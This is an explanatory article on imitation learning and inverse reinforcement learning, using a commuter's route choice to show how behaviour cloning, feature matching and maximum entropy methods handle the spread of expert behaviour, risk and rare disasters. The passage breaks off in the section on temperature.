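# Learning rewards from human demonstrations to match the spread of expert behaviour

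## What can an agent learn from demonstrations?

Imitation learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns a task from recordings of someone doing it. Each recording, called a *demonstration*, contains a sequence of situations and the action the person took in each. Researchers call the person the *expert*, even if they have no special skill.

The approach suits tasks that people can do but cannot easily put into numbers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used highway driving, where a driver weighs following distance, speed and choice of lane, among other things. They noted that they could both drive but did not believe they could confidently specify how much weight to give each factor.

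People also do the same task differently from one day to the next. A commuter might take the motorway on Monday and the side streets on Tuesday. An agent trained on these trips could reproduce the variation, always take one route, or vary in some way the commuter never did, and its average journey time might be the same in every case. How much of the human variation the agent reproduces depends on what the learning method makes it match.

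### A commuter at a junction

Suppose a driver leaving work reaches a junction with two ways home. The motorway takes 20 minutes on a clear day and 50 minutes in a jam. There is a jam one day in five, and the driver cannot see it from the junction. The side streets always take 26 minutes. The driver takes the motorway on seven days out of ten.

The *state* is the driver's current situation, such as being at the junction, on a clear motorway or in a jam. An *action* is a choice open to the driver in that state. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. At the junction, this driver's policy is to take the motorway with probability 0.7 and the side streets with probability 0.3. A *Markovian policy* depends only on the current state and the time step. If a driver leaves the motorway early because the first half of the trip was slow, their policy is Markovian only if the state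 includes the delay so far.

A *trajectory* is one full sequence of states and actions, here one trip home. There are three possible trips:

| Trip | Probability | Minutes | Kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, clear | 0.56 | 20 | 30 |
| Motorway, jammed | 0.14 | 50 | 30 |
| Side streets | 0.30 | 26 | 15 |

A *reward* is a number that scores each step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along one trajectory. If the driver cares only about time, the reward is minus the minutes spent, and the three trips have returns of −20, −50 and −26. Those returns with their probabilities make up the policy's *return distribution*. Its mean, the expected return, is −26. (Most papers also multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. A commute is short enough to ignore this.)

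The last basic term is the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define it as

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

For the commuter, the pair "at the junction, take the motorway" has occupancy 0.7, and "in a jam, drive on" has 0.14. The expected return is the sum of each pair's occupancy times its reward. If the policy depends only on the current state, the occupancy measure also determines the policy. For example, dividing 0.7 by the junction's total occupancy of 1 gives the probability of choosing the motorway.

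### Copying actions or inferring a reward

*Behaviour cloning* treats imitation as a prediction problem. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe collecting demonstrations, choosing a form for the policy (such as a neural network), choosing a loss that measures how far its predictions are from the expert's actions, and adjusting the policy to reduce that loss. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions. If 70 of 100 recorded commutes use the motorway, the log-likelihood of a motorway probability $p$ is $70\log p + 30\log(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0.7$. So cloning can, in principle, recover the split between routes, not just the average journey. In practice this depends on the form of the policy, and *Physical AI* treats preserving alternative valid behaviours as a separate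 objective.

The well-known weakness of cloning is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the agent to a state slightly outside the demonstrations, where its predictions are worse, and the next mistake takes it further out. Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift. One remedy is the DAgger algorithm, which runs the learned policy, has the expert label the states it reached with the actions they would have taken, and retrains on the enlarged data.

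*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead looks for a reward that explains the expert's behaviour. The agent can then use ordinary reinforcement learning to find its own policy that earns a high return under that reward. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may include "turn right at this intersection", which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited, while a learned reward may include a preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies on any street. A reward can also carry over to an agent with a different body, for which the expert's exact movements would be wrong or impossible.

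Route planning has also provided one of the largest tests of IRL. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) models a worldwide road network with about 200 million states, where each state is a road segment and each action is a turn. One reason to learn a reward rather than a policy is that the same score for each turn works for every destination, while a policy needs separate instructions for each destination. On a test set of metropolitan areas, the route with the shortest predicted travel time exactly matched 40% of recorded drives, and the route ranked highest by the best IRL model matched 50%. Better knowledge of the roads could not raise this to 100%, because people drive between the same two points in different ways and a single route cannot match them all.

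### Why the reward is ambiguous

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave IRL its modern formulation in 2000 and recognised that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, if a driver always uses the side streets, a reward of 1 for the side streets and 0 for the motorway explains the choice, and so does 100 against 0. A reward of 0 for both also explains it, because the two routes are then equally good. In general, a constant reward makes every policy optimal as long as all trajectories have the same length, so it can explain any behaviour.

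Ng and Russell also worked out which rewards fit, as Jordan Alexander recounts in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Suppose that the expert takes action $a_1$ in every state. Let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under action $a$, and let $R$ list the reward of each state. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

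$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the long-run value of each state under the expert's policy, so the condition means that departing from that policy for one step never leads, on average, to better states. Setting $R$ to zero satisfies this condition. To avoid such trivial solutions, Ng and Russell also favoured rewards that are small, are zero in most states, and create a wide gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one. These preferences are a reasonable way to choose among rewards that satisfy the condition, but the demonstrations provide no evidence for them.

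*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) points out that more demonstrations of the same kind cannot single out one reward, because infinitely many rewards will still fit them. It describes a line of work that estimates the whole *feasible set* of fitting rewards instead of choosing one. If the expert may also fall short of the best policy by up to some amount, this set can grow but not shrink.

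Changing the model of the expert doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) sets out three standard models: the expert acts optimally, acts optimally with an added bonus for randomness (the model behind maximum entropy IRL), or chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability. Under each model, a set of different rewards fits the expert's behaviour. The first model also can't explain how often an expert makes each choice. If the commuter is optimal and uses both routes, the routes must be exactly tied, so the reward can't explain why the commuter takes one of them seven days in ten rather than five.

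For the model with a randomness bonus, Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, states precisely what stays unknown. In that model the log-probabilities of two actions in a state differ by exactly the difference in their total value, meaning the reward now plus everything that follows. The commuter's 70–30 split would put the motorway ahead by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. But the split does not show how much of the advantage comes now and how much later. One can take any function $\Phi$ of the state and change the reward to

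$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the next state, and the behaviour stays the same. It is like charging drivers a toll as they enter the motorway and refunding it, with interest, as they leave. Two rewards produce the same policy in this model if and only if they differ by a term of this kind. Economists, who have studied the same model under the name of dynamic discrete choice, usually settle the matter by declaring the reward of one action in each state to be known. In a classic study of bus maintenance that action was replacing the engine.

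### Matching the expert without finding the reward

The ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) observes that this is true in many papers, because in their applications every reward in the feasible set works as well as the true one. Abbeel and Ng wanted a policy that does as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, and they showed that an agent can find one without learning what that reward is.

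They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. A feature is some quantity that one can measure in each state, such as distance driven or whether a collision has just occurred. The weights $w$ are unknown. Because the sum is linear, the weights come outside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

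The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's *feature expectations*, the average total of each feature over its trajectories. If the commuter's features are minutes and kilometres, the averages from the table are 26 minutes and 25.5 kilometres. Suppose each minute lowers the commuter's reward by $a$ and each kilometre lowers it by $b$. The expected return is then $-26a - 25.5b$. Any agent that also averages 26 minutes and 25.5 kilometres has the same expected return, whatever $a$ and $b$ are.

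An approximate match gives an approximate guarantee. Write $\mu_E$ for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose that the agent's lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of them. If the weight vector has length at most 1, then

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \le \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \le \epsilon.$$

To find such a policy, the algorithm builds a collection of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. In each round, it computes the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and adds that policy to the collection. It stops when no permitted weights give the expert a margin above $\epsilon$.

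At that point at least one policy in the collection comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert's performance under the true weights, though nobody knows which. The designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or the agent can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each trajectory and following it to the end. The probabilities are chosen to bring the mixture's feature expectations as close as possible to the expert's, not to model how the expert's behaviour varied. With $k$ features, the number of rounds and the number of demonstrations that suffice both grow in proportion to $k/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving $\epsilon$ roughly quadruples both.

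Abbeel and Ng tested whether an algorithm could learn driving styles from demonstrations in a simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately terrible, and the algorithm learned a policy for each. In the careful style, the demonstrator spent 60% of the time in the right lane and 20% in the middle lane, and the learned policy spent 60% and 23%. When trying to hit as many cars as possible, the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in each of those lanes, while the learned policy spent 58% in the right lane and 32% in the middle. Abbeel and Ng judged by eye that the policies reproduced all five styles, since they had no true reward to score against.

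The guarantee holds even if the expert is not optimal, so an agent that matches an error-prone driver loses as much reward to mistakes, on average, as the driver does. However, the features have to cover what the expert cares about. If they nearly do, the agent's possible shortfall grows only in proportion to the largest error in the reward. If they do not, the agent can do at least as well as the expert on every reward the features can express without behaving like the expert, as Ho and Ermon point out.

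### Four kinds of spread

Even with perfect features, the guarantee covers only averages. Behaviour can vary around an average in several ways, and one kind of variation can occur without the others.

The simplest kind of spread is in the actions at one moment, such as the 70–30 split at the junction. Behaviour can also vary across whole trajectories. Suppose two drivers each pass through two junctions in a row and go left half the time at each. The first tosses a coin at each junction and uses all four routes equally often. The second decides before setting out, and goes left at both or right at both. The two drivers have the same split at each junction and the same occupancy measure, but the second never uses two of the four routes.

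The spread in an expert's returns does not closely follow the variation in their actions. Someone who takes the motorway every day always makes the same choice, but gets home in 20 minutes on some days and 50 on others because the traffic varies. Someone who alternates between two side-street routes that always take 26 minutes gets the same return every day, even though their actions vary.

Spread can also come from differences between people. Suppose that 70 commuters always take the motorway and 30 never do. If we record one trip from each, the data look just like single trips from 100 people who all choose at random with 70–30 odds. An agent fitted to either data set learns to mix the routes, although nobody in the first group does. The agent also cannot tell from the data whether someone who took a slower route preferred it or made a mistake.

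### Measuring the difference between two distributions

*Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. Motorway trips average 26 minutes, with clear days 6 minutes below the mean and jammed days 24 above it. The variance is therefore $0.8 \times 6^2 + 0.2 \times 24^2 = 144$, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 12 minutes. Side-street trips have the same mean and a variance of zero.

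Variance sums up one distribution in one number, and two very different distributions can share it. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two distributions outcome by outcome:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Let $P$ be the commuter's 70–30 split and $Q$ that of an agent that takes the motorway 90% of the time. With natural logarithms, $D(P\|Q)$ is about 0.15 and $D(Q\|P)$ about 0.12. The two directions differ far more if the agent never uses the side streets. Then $D(P\|Q)$ is infinite, because the agent gives zero probability to a route the expert takes, while $D(Q\|P)$ is only about 0.36. Behaviour cloning by maximum likelihood minimises $D(P\|Q)$, so in theory it severely penalises an agent for dropping a route that the expert uses.

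KL divergence ignores how far apart the outcomes are. The *Wasserstein distance* is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose an agent cuts the chance of a motorway jam from 20% to 10%. Turning the old distribution of journey times into the new one means moving a probability of 0.1 from 50 minutes to 20, a distance of $0.1 \times 30 = 3$ minutes. If the journey took 500 minutes in a jam, the Wasserstein distance would be 48 minutes, but the KL divergence would not change. The commuter's two routes have equal mean journey times, but their KL divergence is infinite in both directions because no journey time occurs on both. Their Wasserstein distance is still finite, at $0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 24 = 9.6$ minutes.

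## What is lost when only the average is matched?

An agent can match an expert's average action, average number of visits to each state, or average return. If it takes the average action, it may fail the task completely. An agent that matches the average return does well overall, but its worst attempts may be far worse than any of the expert's.

### Steering around an obstacle

Suppose a car is heading straight for an obstacle. Half of the experts steer to −1 and pass it on the left, and half steer to +1 and pass it on the right. Any value between −0.5 and 0.5 ends in a collision. A learner has to pick one steering value $c$, and its loss is the average squared difference between $c$ and what the experts did:

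$$\tfrac12(-1-c)^2 + \tfrac12(1-c)^2 = 1 + c^2.$$

The loss is smallest at $c = 0$, in the middle of the obstacle.

The same thing happens with any other set of actions. Let $A$ be the expert's action in some situation and $m$ its mean. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(A-c)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(A-m)^2] + 2(m-c)\,\mathbb{E}[A-m] + (m-c)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(A) + (m-c)^2.$$

The middle term vanishes because deviations from the mean average out to zero. The variance doesn't depend on $c$, so the best choice is always $c = m$. A neural network trained on squared error solves this problem separately for each state it can distinguish, so its ideal output is the *conditional mean*, the average expert action given the current state. More data and a bigger network bring the learner's output closer to that average, which here is also closer to the obstacle.

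In *Mixture Density Networks*, Bishop (1994) pointed out that the conditional mean is a very limited description whenever a problem has several correct answers. One of his test problems was a robot arm, which can often reach the same point with its elbow up or down. Averaging the joint angles of the two poses puts the hand somewhere else.

Switching from squared to absolute error reliably avoids the collision only when more experts pass on one side than the other. If they split evenly, the average absolute error is exactly 1 for every $c$ from −1 to +1, so the learner has no reason to prefer passing the obstacle to hitting it. If 70% go right, absolute error is lowest at +1, which is safe, whereas squared error is lowest at $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, which is still a collision.

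In theory, maximum likelihood severely penalises a learner for dropping a strategy that the expert uses. Behaviour cloning still fails here because of the form of the policy. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) notes that maximum likelihood becomes squared error when the policy has to be a single Gaussian, or bell curve, with the same fixed width in every direction. Such a policy has only one peak, so it cannot have a separate peak for each of the expert's strategies.

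Suppose we now let the learner choose the width as well. It fits a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and both figures match the experts exactly. The probability of a collision is

$$P(-0.5 < A < 0.5) = 2\Phi(0.5) - 1 \approx 0.38,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. None of the experts collide, and the learner collides 38% of the time. On another 13% of approaches it steers beyond 1.5 in one direction or the other, which is harder than any expert did. So matching the mean and the variance is not enough. The policy needs a form that can put probability in two separate places, as mixtures and other generative action models can.

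Wang, Dasari and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulate by Seeing*, tested this problem on a real robot arm that had to push an object to a target without disturbing an obstacle in between. They collected 100 demonstrations, half going left around the obstacle and half going right. A policy trained on squared error pushed straight ahead and failed in all 20 trials. The same method had succeeded 70% of the time on an ordinary pushing task, also with 100 demonstrations, so averaging very likely caused the failure.

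Two other methods succeeded in 95% and 90% of the trials. The better one considers many candidate actions and takes the one that should bring the scene closest to the goal, rather than predicting the expert's action. Its success rate doesn't show whether it reproduced the even split, because a robot that went left every time would have scored just as well.

### Two turns in a row

This kind of mismatch affects returns, as in the example of the driver who, with equal chance, goes left at both junctions or right at both. If the learner's state at the second junction doesn't include the first turn, the learner can match this driver's occupancy measure only by tossing a coin at each junction.

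Let the reward be 1 for each left turn. The driver then gets a return of 0 or 2, while the learner gets 0, 1 or 2:

| | Expert | Coin at each junction | Closest Markovian policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of return 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Probability of return 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Probability of return 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Mean return | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Variance of return | 1 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
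| Wasserstein distance from expert | 0 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The expert's returns are always 1 away from their mean, so their variance is 1. The learner's returns are 1 away from their mean half the time and equal to it otherwise, so their variance is 0.5. To turn the learner's distribution of returns into the expert's, we move a probability of 0.25 from 1 to 0 and another 0.25 from 1 to 2, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.5.

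Could the learner do better by giving up on the occupancy measure? Suppose it goes left with probability $p$ at each junction. Its distance from the expert is

$$W(p) = \left|(1-p)^2 - \tfrac12\right| + \left|p^2 - \tfrac12\right|.$$

The two terms compare how often the drivers get returns of 0 and 2. For a Markovian policy that cannot see the first turn, the distance is smallest at $p = 1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, where it is $\sqrt2 - 1$, or about 0.41. By symmetry, $p \approx 0.29$ gives the same distance, and using different probabilities at the two junctions doesn't reduce it. The policy with $p \approx 0.71$ gets a return of 2 exactly as often as the expert, but its mean is wrong and its variance is further from the expert's than before.

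The problem disappears if the state records the first turn, because the learner can then repeat that turn. Methods that match the whole distribution of returns therefore give the policy some memory, such as a running total of the reward so far.

An agent without memory can also vary too much. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, describe an expert who gets a reward of 1 or 0 by luck, then chooses the other reward at the last step, so the return is always 1. A learner that doesn't remember the earlier reward gets a return of 1 half the time and 0 or 2 otherwise. Its Wasserstein distance from the expert is 0.5, whatever probabilities it uses for the final choice. People often behave like this expert. Someone running late walks faster, so their arrival times vary less than the delays along the way would suggest.

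Even whether the averages match depends on what the state includes. Suppose that going left once and right once, in either order, leads to a locked gate. The expert never reaches the gate, but the coin-tossing learner reaches it on half of its trips. If the state includes neither the first turn nor the gate, the occupancy measures still match, and no reward based on that state can penalise the learner for reaching the gate.

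### A rare disaster

Three policies for driving a delivery van have the same expected return, 90. The careful policy earns 90 on every trip. The fast policy earns 100 on 99 trips out of 100 and −900 on the other, when the van crashes. The hopeful policy earns 80 on 99 trips out of 100 and 1,080 on the other, when the customer pays a large bonus.

We can compare the policies' worst trips using *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over a chosen fraction of cases with the lowest returns. The worst 5% of the fast policy's trips are the 1% that crash and another 4% that earn 100, so its CVaR at 5% is $(0.01 \times -900 + 0.04 \times 100)/0.05 = -100$.

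| Policy | Mean return | Variance | Average over worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Fast | 90 | 9,900 | −100 |
| Hopeful | 90 | 9,900 | 80 |

An agent that matches only the expected return could learn any of these policies from a careful expert. Matching the variance as well would rule out the fast policy for that expert, but it would not distinguish the fast policy from the hopeful one, because returns far above the mean add as much to the variance as returns equally far below it.

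Matching the occupancy measure is stricter than matching only the average. If crashing is a state, the learner has to crash as often as the expert. But it can still distribute smaller losses differently across trips. An expert who scrapes the van once on each of ten trips has the same occupancy measure as a learner who scrapes it ten times on one trip and never on the other nine, as long as the state doesn't include a count of the damage.

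Rare disasters are also hard to find by testing. A fast driver who crashes on 1% of trips completes 50 trips without a crash about 61% of the time, since $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$. Fifty demonstrations, or fifty test runs of the trained agent, will usually look safe.

In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) examined the worst trajectories of agents trained with Ho and Ermon's adversarial method, in which the agent learns to make its states and actions hard to distinguish from the expert's. On four of five simulated control tasks, the agent's worst tenth of trajectories had a lower average return than the expert's. For a simulated humanoid, that average was 1,299 for the agent and 4,591 for the expert. On the fifth task, which involved walking, the agent's average was higher, at 3,359 against 2,311.

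These figures are fairly rough, since each comes from 50 trajectories and the worst tenth is only about five of them. A lower average return would also pull the figure down, and the expert was a trained neural network, not a person. But the results show that an agent trained with a leading method of the time could have a much worse tail than the expert it copied.

### When does the spread matter?

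Safety is the most obvious case, because time saved on other trips does not make up for a crash that injures someone. In principle, the designer could give the crash a sufficiently bad reward and go back to matching averages, but that requires knowing the right number, and people often turn to demonstrations because they don't know it.

The spread also matters when simulating people, even if nobody is averse to risk. Suppose a planner wants to know how busy the motorway will be, and has 100 commuters like the one who takes it seven days in ten. Both routes take 26 minutes on average, so a model that sends everyone down the motorway gets the average journey time right but puts 100 cars there instead of about 70. A model that gives each commuter a 70% chance of taking the motorway would get the traffic right, but if some of them always take it, the model would be wrong about what happens when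 one of those people moves away.

An agent may also need the other strategies as fallbacks. *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards* (Freymuth, Becker and Neumann, 2021) studies a path-planning task with several efficient routes. Averaging the routes gives a poor path, and learning only one works until that route is blocked. The paper's method learns a reward that is high along many routes, including some that the policy used in training had not covered, so a new policy trained on that reward can still reach the goal by another route. The experiments were small simulations. In practice, a robot would also need to notice the blockage and have time to retrain or choose another route.

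The fourth case is inferring how someone feels about risk. Suppose the van driver knows that a crash costs 700, so that fast driving earns $0.99 \times 100 - 0.01 \times 700 = 92$ on average, but still chooses careful driving, which earns 90. If we assume that the driver only cares about averages, we must conclude that a crash costs at least 900. That estimate explains the choice, but it is too high and may give wrong predictions when the odds change.

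*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) tested whether modelling risk attitude improves predictions. Ten people in a driving simulator followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. The researchers fitted two models to one minute of each person's driving and tested them on another minute. One model assumed the driver minimises expected cost. The other assumed the driver considers a range of possible probabilities and prepares for the worst of them, and it learned that range along with the costs.

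For a cautious driver who stayed about six car lengths back, the risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance about 22% more accurately than the risk-neutral model. For a driver who stayed about three car lengths back and seemed to care only about averages, the two models did about equally well. Both models inferred similar cost functions for the cautious driver, so the gain came mostly from the risk-sensitive model's range of braking probabilities. The cautious driver behaved as if the car in front would brake with a probability between 0.5 and 0.85, when the true probability was 0.3.

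Ten drivers is a small sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if risk attitude matters for some people and not others. It's less clear that the model measured attitude, because the researchers did not tell the drivers how often the leading car would brake. The cautious driver may have disliked risk or overestimated the danger.

### When is the average enough?

If the score is known and only its total matters, the spread of returns is irrelevant. A company that runs 10,000 independent deliveries with the fast policy expects to earn 900,000, with a standard deviation of about 9,950, or roughly 1% of that. If −900 fully accounts for the harm of a crash, the company has little reason to prefer the careful policy. This reasoning fails if one crash could close the company, or if one icy morning could cause fifty crashes.

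The same holds for the spread of actions in many robot tasks, where any action that works is good enough. Copying all of the expert's variation could even do harm, since some of it consists of mistakes. In the steering example, always going right works perfectly unless something blocks the right side. *ABC* (2022) presents a method designed to settle on one of the demonstrated strategies. In a simulated navigation task with two possible targets, this method succeeded, while ordinary cloning predicted an action close to the average and failed.

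On many standard tests, the average action works. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) used the same network designs on 28 benchmarks to compare policies trained on squared error with generative policies, which turn random noise into a sample from a learned distribution of actions. The generative policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision.

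They also replaced a generative policy's sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. Success fell only from 97% to 95% at pushing a T-shaped block, from 99% to 97% on a set of kitchen tasks, and from 80% to 76% at Tool-Hang, a precise assembly task. If the policies had learned strategies as different as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, averaging their actions should have caused far more failures.

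When Pan and colleagues used human demonstrations, the generative policies led by 78% to 58%. They still led by 72% to 64% when the demonstrations came from a deterministic policy, and this smaller lead cannot come from capturing several strategies. Human variation may, however, explain part of the larger lead.

The demonstrations in these benchmarks contain very little real choice, so results on them don't show that averaging is generally safe. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) estimated how many distinct strategies the experts used in similar situations. Looking 30 actions ahead, they found between 1.0 and 1.2 on average in five common simulation datasets, including the block-pushing and kitchen tasks. The estimate was about 2.3 in a dataset they built for comparison, in which a surgical robot grasps tissue in one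 of two ways.

On the tissue task, the policy trained on squared error averaged the two grasps and never succeeded. It also failed every time on four simulated navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 strategies. Another model learned only one of the two grasps and still succeeded 85% of the time. Losing one grasp matters little if the robot only has to grasp the tissue. But someone who wanted to simulate the surgeons, or who needed the other grasp when something was in the way, would have reason to object to either model.

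## Where does the spread in maximum entropy IRL come from?

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a policy, or a mixture of policies, whose average features come close to the expert's. Many policies usually meet this condition, and the spread of their behaviour can differ greatly. Maximum entropy IRL picks the most random of them. An agent trained this way varies in its behaviour, but the amount of variation follows from the rule for choosing among policies. The method doesn't compare the agent's spread with the expert's unless the designer adds features that capture the expert's spread.

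Earlier methods looked for a reward under which the expert beats every alternative by a clear margin. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts the objection that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the features always miss something the expert cared about.

### The most random way to match the averages

The *entropy* of a distribution $P$ over trajectories is $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$. It is zero when one trajectory is certain and highest when all are equally likely. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the expert's average features. They argued that any other matching distribution may favour some trajectories in ways that the features do not imply.

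Suppose for now that every action has a certain outcome. Let $f_\tau$ be the features added up along trajectory $\tau$, and $\tilde f$ their average over the demonstrations. The problem is

$$\max_P\; -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) f_\tau = \tilde f,\quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1.$$

To solve it, attach a vector of multipliers $w$ to the first constraint and a multiplier $\nu$ to the second, then set the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero:

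$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + w\cdot f_\tau + \nu = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\tau) = \frac{e^{w\cdot f_\tau}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau} e^{w\cdot f_{\tau}}.$$

The multipliers act as reward weights. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by $e$, or about 2.72. This exponential form follows from maximising entropy rather than from observations of how people choose.

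### Fitting the weights

The weights that solve this problem also make the demonstrations as likely as possible. The average log-likelihood of a demonstration is $w\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(w)$, and its gradient is

$$\tilde f - \frac{1}{Z(w)}\sum_\tau f_\tau\, e^{w\cdot f_\tau} = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau) f_\tau,$$

the expert's average features minus the model's. If the expert's trips average 26 minutes and the model's average 30, the gradient for minutes is −4. Learning then lowers the weight on minutes, which makes long trips less likely, and it stops when the averages agree.

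The demonstrations enter this calculation only through $\tilde f$. Two experts with the same averages therefore produce the same likelihood function and the same policy, however many demonstrations each provides.

A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the model's averages in two passes. The first works backwards from the destination and adds up, for each road segment, the exponentiated rewards of every way to finish the trip. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each turn. The second pass works forwards from the start and uses those probabilities to find how often the model's routes use each segment.

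"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. The model's most probable route covered at least 90% of the driver's route on 53.0% of test trips, compared with 46.6% for a maximum margin method and 43.1% for predicting the fastest route.

These figures are based on one predicted route per trip, so they don't test the spread. The average log-probability of the recorded trips is at least a partial test. It was −6.85 for maximum entropy and −7.91 for a model that assigns probabilities turn by turn, so a typical trip was about 2.9 times as probable under maximum entropy. Part of that gain may come from how Ziebart and colleagues trained their model, which spread probability only over a preselected set of reasonably good routes.

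### When the environment is random

Some of what happens along a trajectory depends on chance, such as whether a commuter who takes the motorway gets stuck in a jam. Ziebart and colleagues handled this with an approximation that multiplies each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probabilities of the chance events along it. They assumed that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. When the effect is large, the model gives too much probability to risky actions.

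In the earlier example, the motorway takes 20 minutes on four days in five and 50 minutes on the fifth, while the side streets always take 26. If each minute lowers the reward by 0.1, the clear motorway trip scores $0.8e^{-2} \approx 0.108$, the jammed one $0.2e^{-5} \approx 0.001$, and the side streets $e^{-2.6} \approx 0.074$. The motorway gets 60% of the total, although both routes average 26 minutes. If each minute lowers the reward by 1, the motorway gets 99.7%. Nearly all of the motorway's share comes from the clear trip, as if the driver could avoid the jam by giving up a little reward.

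*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a harsher example, in which a shortcut leads to the goal half the time and to a reward of −100 otherwise. If later rewards are discounted heavily enough, the model predicts that the agent will prefer the shortcut to a longer path that always reaches the goal.

Maximising the entropy of whole trips, traffic included, goes wrong in another way, because it favours routes with less predictable traffic. Whether the motorway jams is random, which adds about 0.50 to the entropy of every motorway day. A driver with no preference would then take the motorway 62% of the time. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the added entropy "bonus entropy".

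In 2010 Ziebart, with Bagnell and Dey, removed it by switching to *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the person's own choices:

$$H(A\,\|\,S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Gleave and Toyer go through the new maximisation step by step. It again produces reward weights $w$, and the policy now satisfies the *soft Bellman equations*:

$$Q_t(s,a) = w\cdot\phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a],$$
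$$V_t(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)}, \qquad \pi_t(a\mid s) = e^{Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the value of taking an action and $V$ is the value of being in a state. One solves the equations backwards from the last step, where $Q$ is the immediate reward. Ordinary planning would set $V$ to the largest $Q$, but this version uses a soft maximum, which is higher when there are several good options. If each minute lowers the reward by 0.1, both of the commuter's routes have $Q = -2.6$, so the policy splits them 50–50 and $V = -2.6 + \ln 2 \approx -1.91$. The split stays at 50–50 whatever the penalty per minute, because $Q$ now averages over the random travel times and both routes have the same average.

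The gradient is still the expert's average features minus the model's. If the outcomes of actions are deterministic, the equations give the same distribution over trajectories as the 2008 method.

### Temperature

One can also give the entropy term a weight $\lambda$, called the *temperature*. The policy then takes the form

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}},$$

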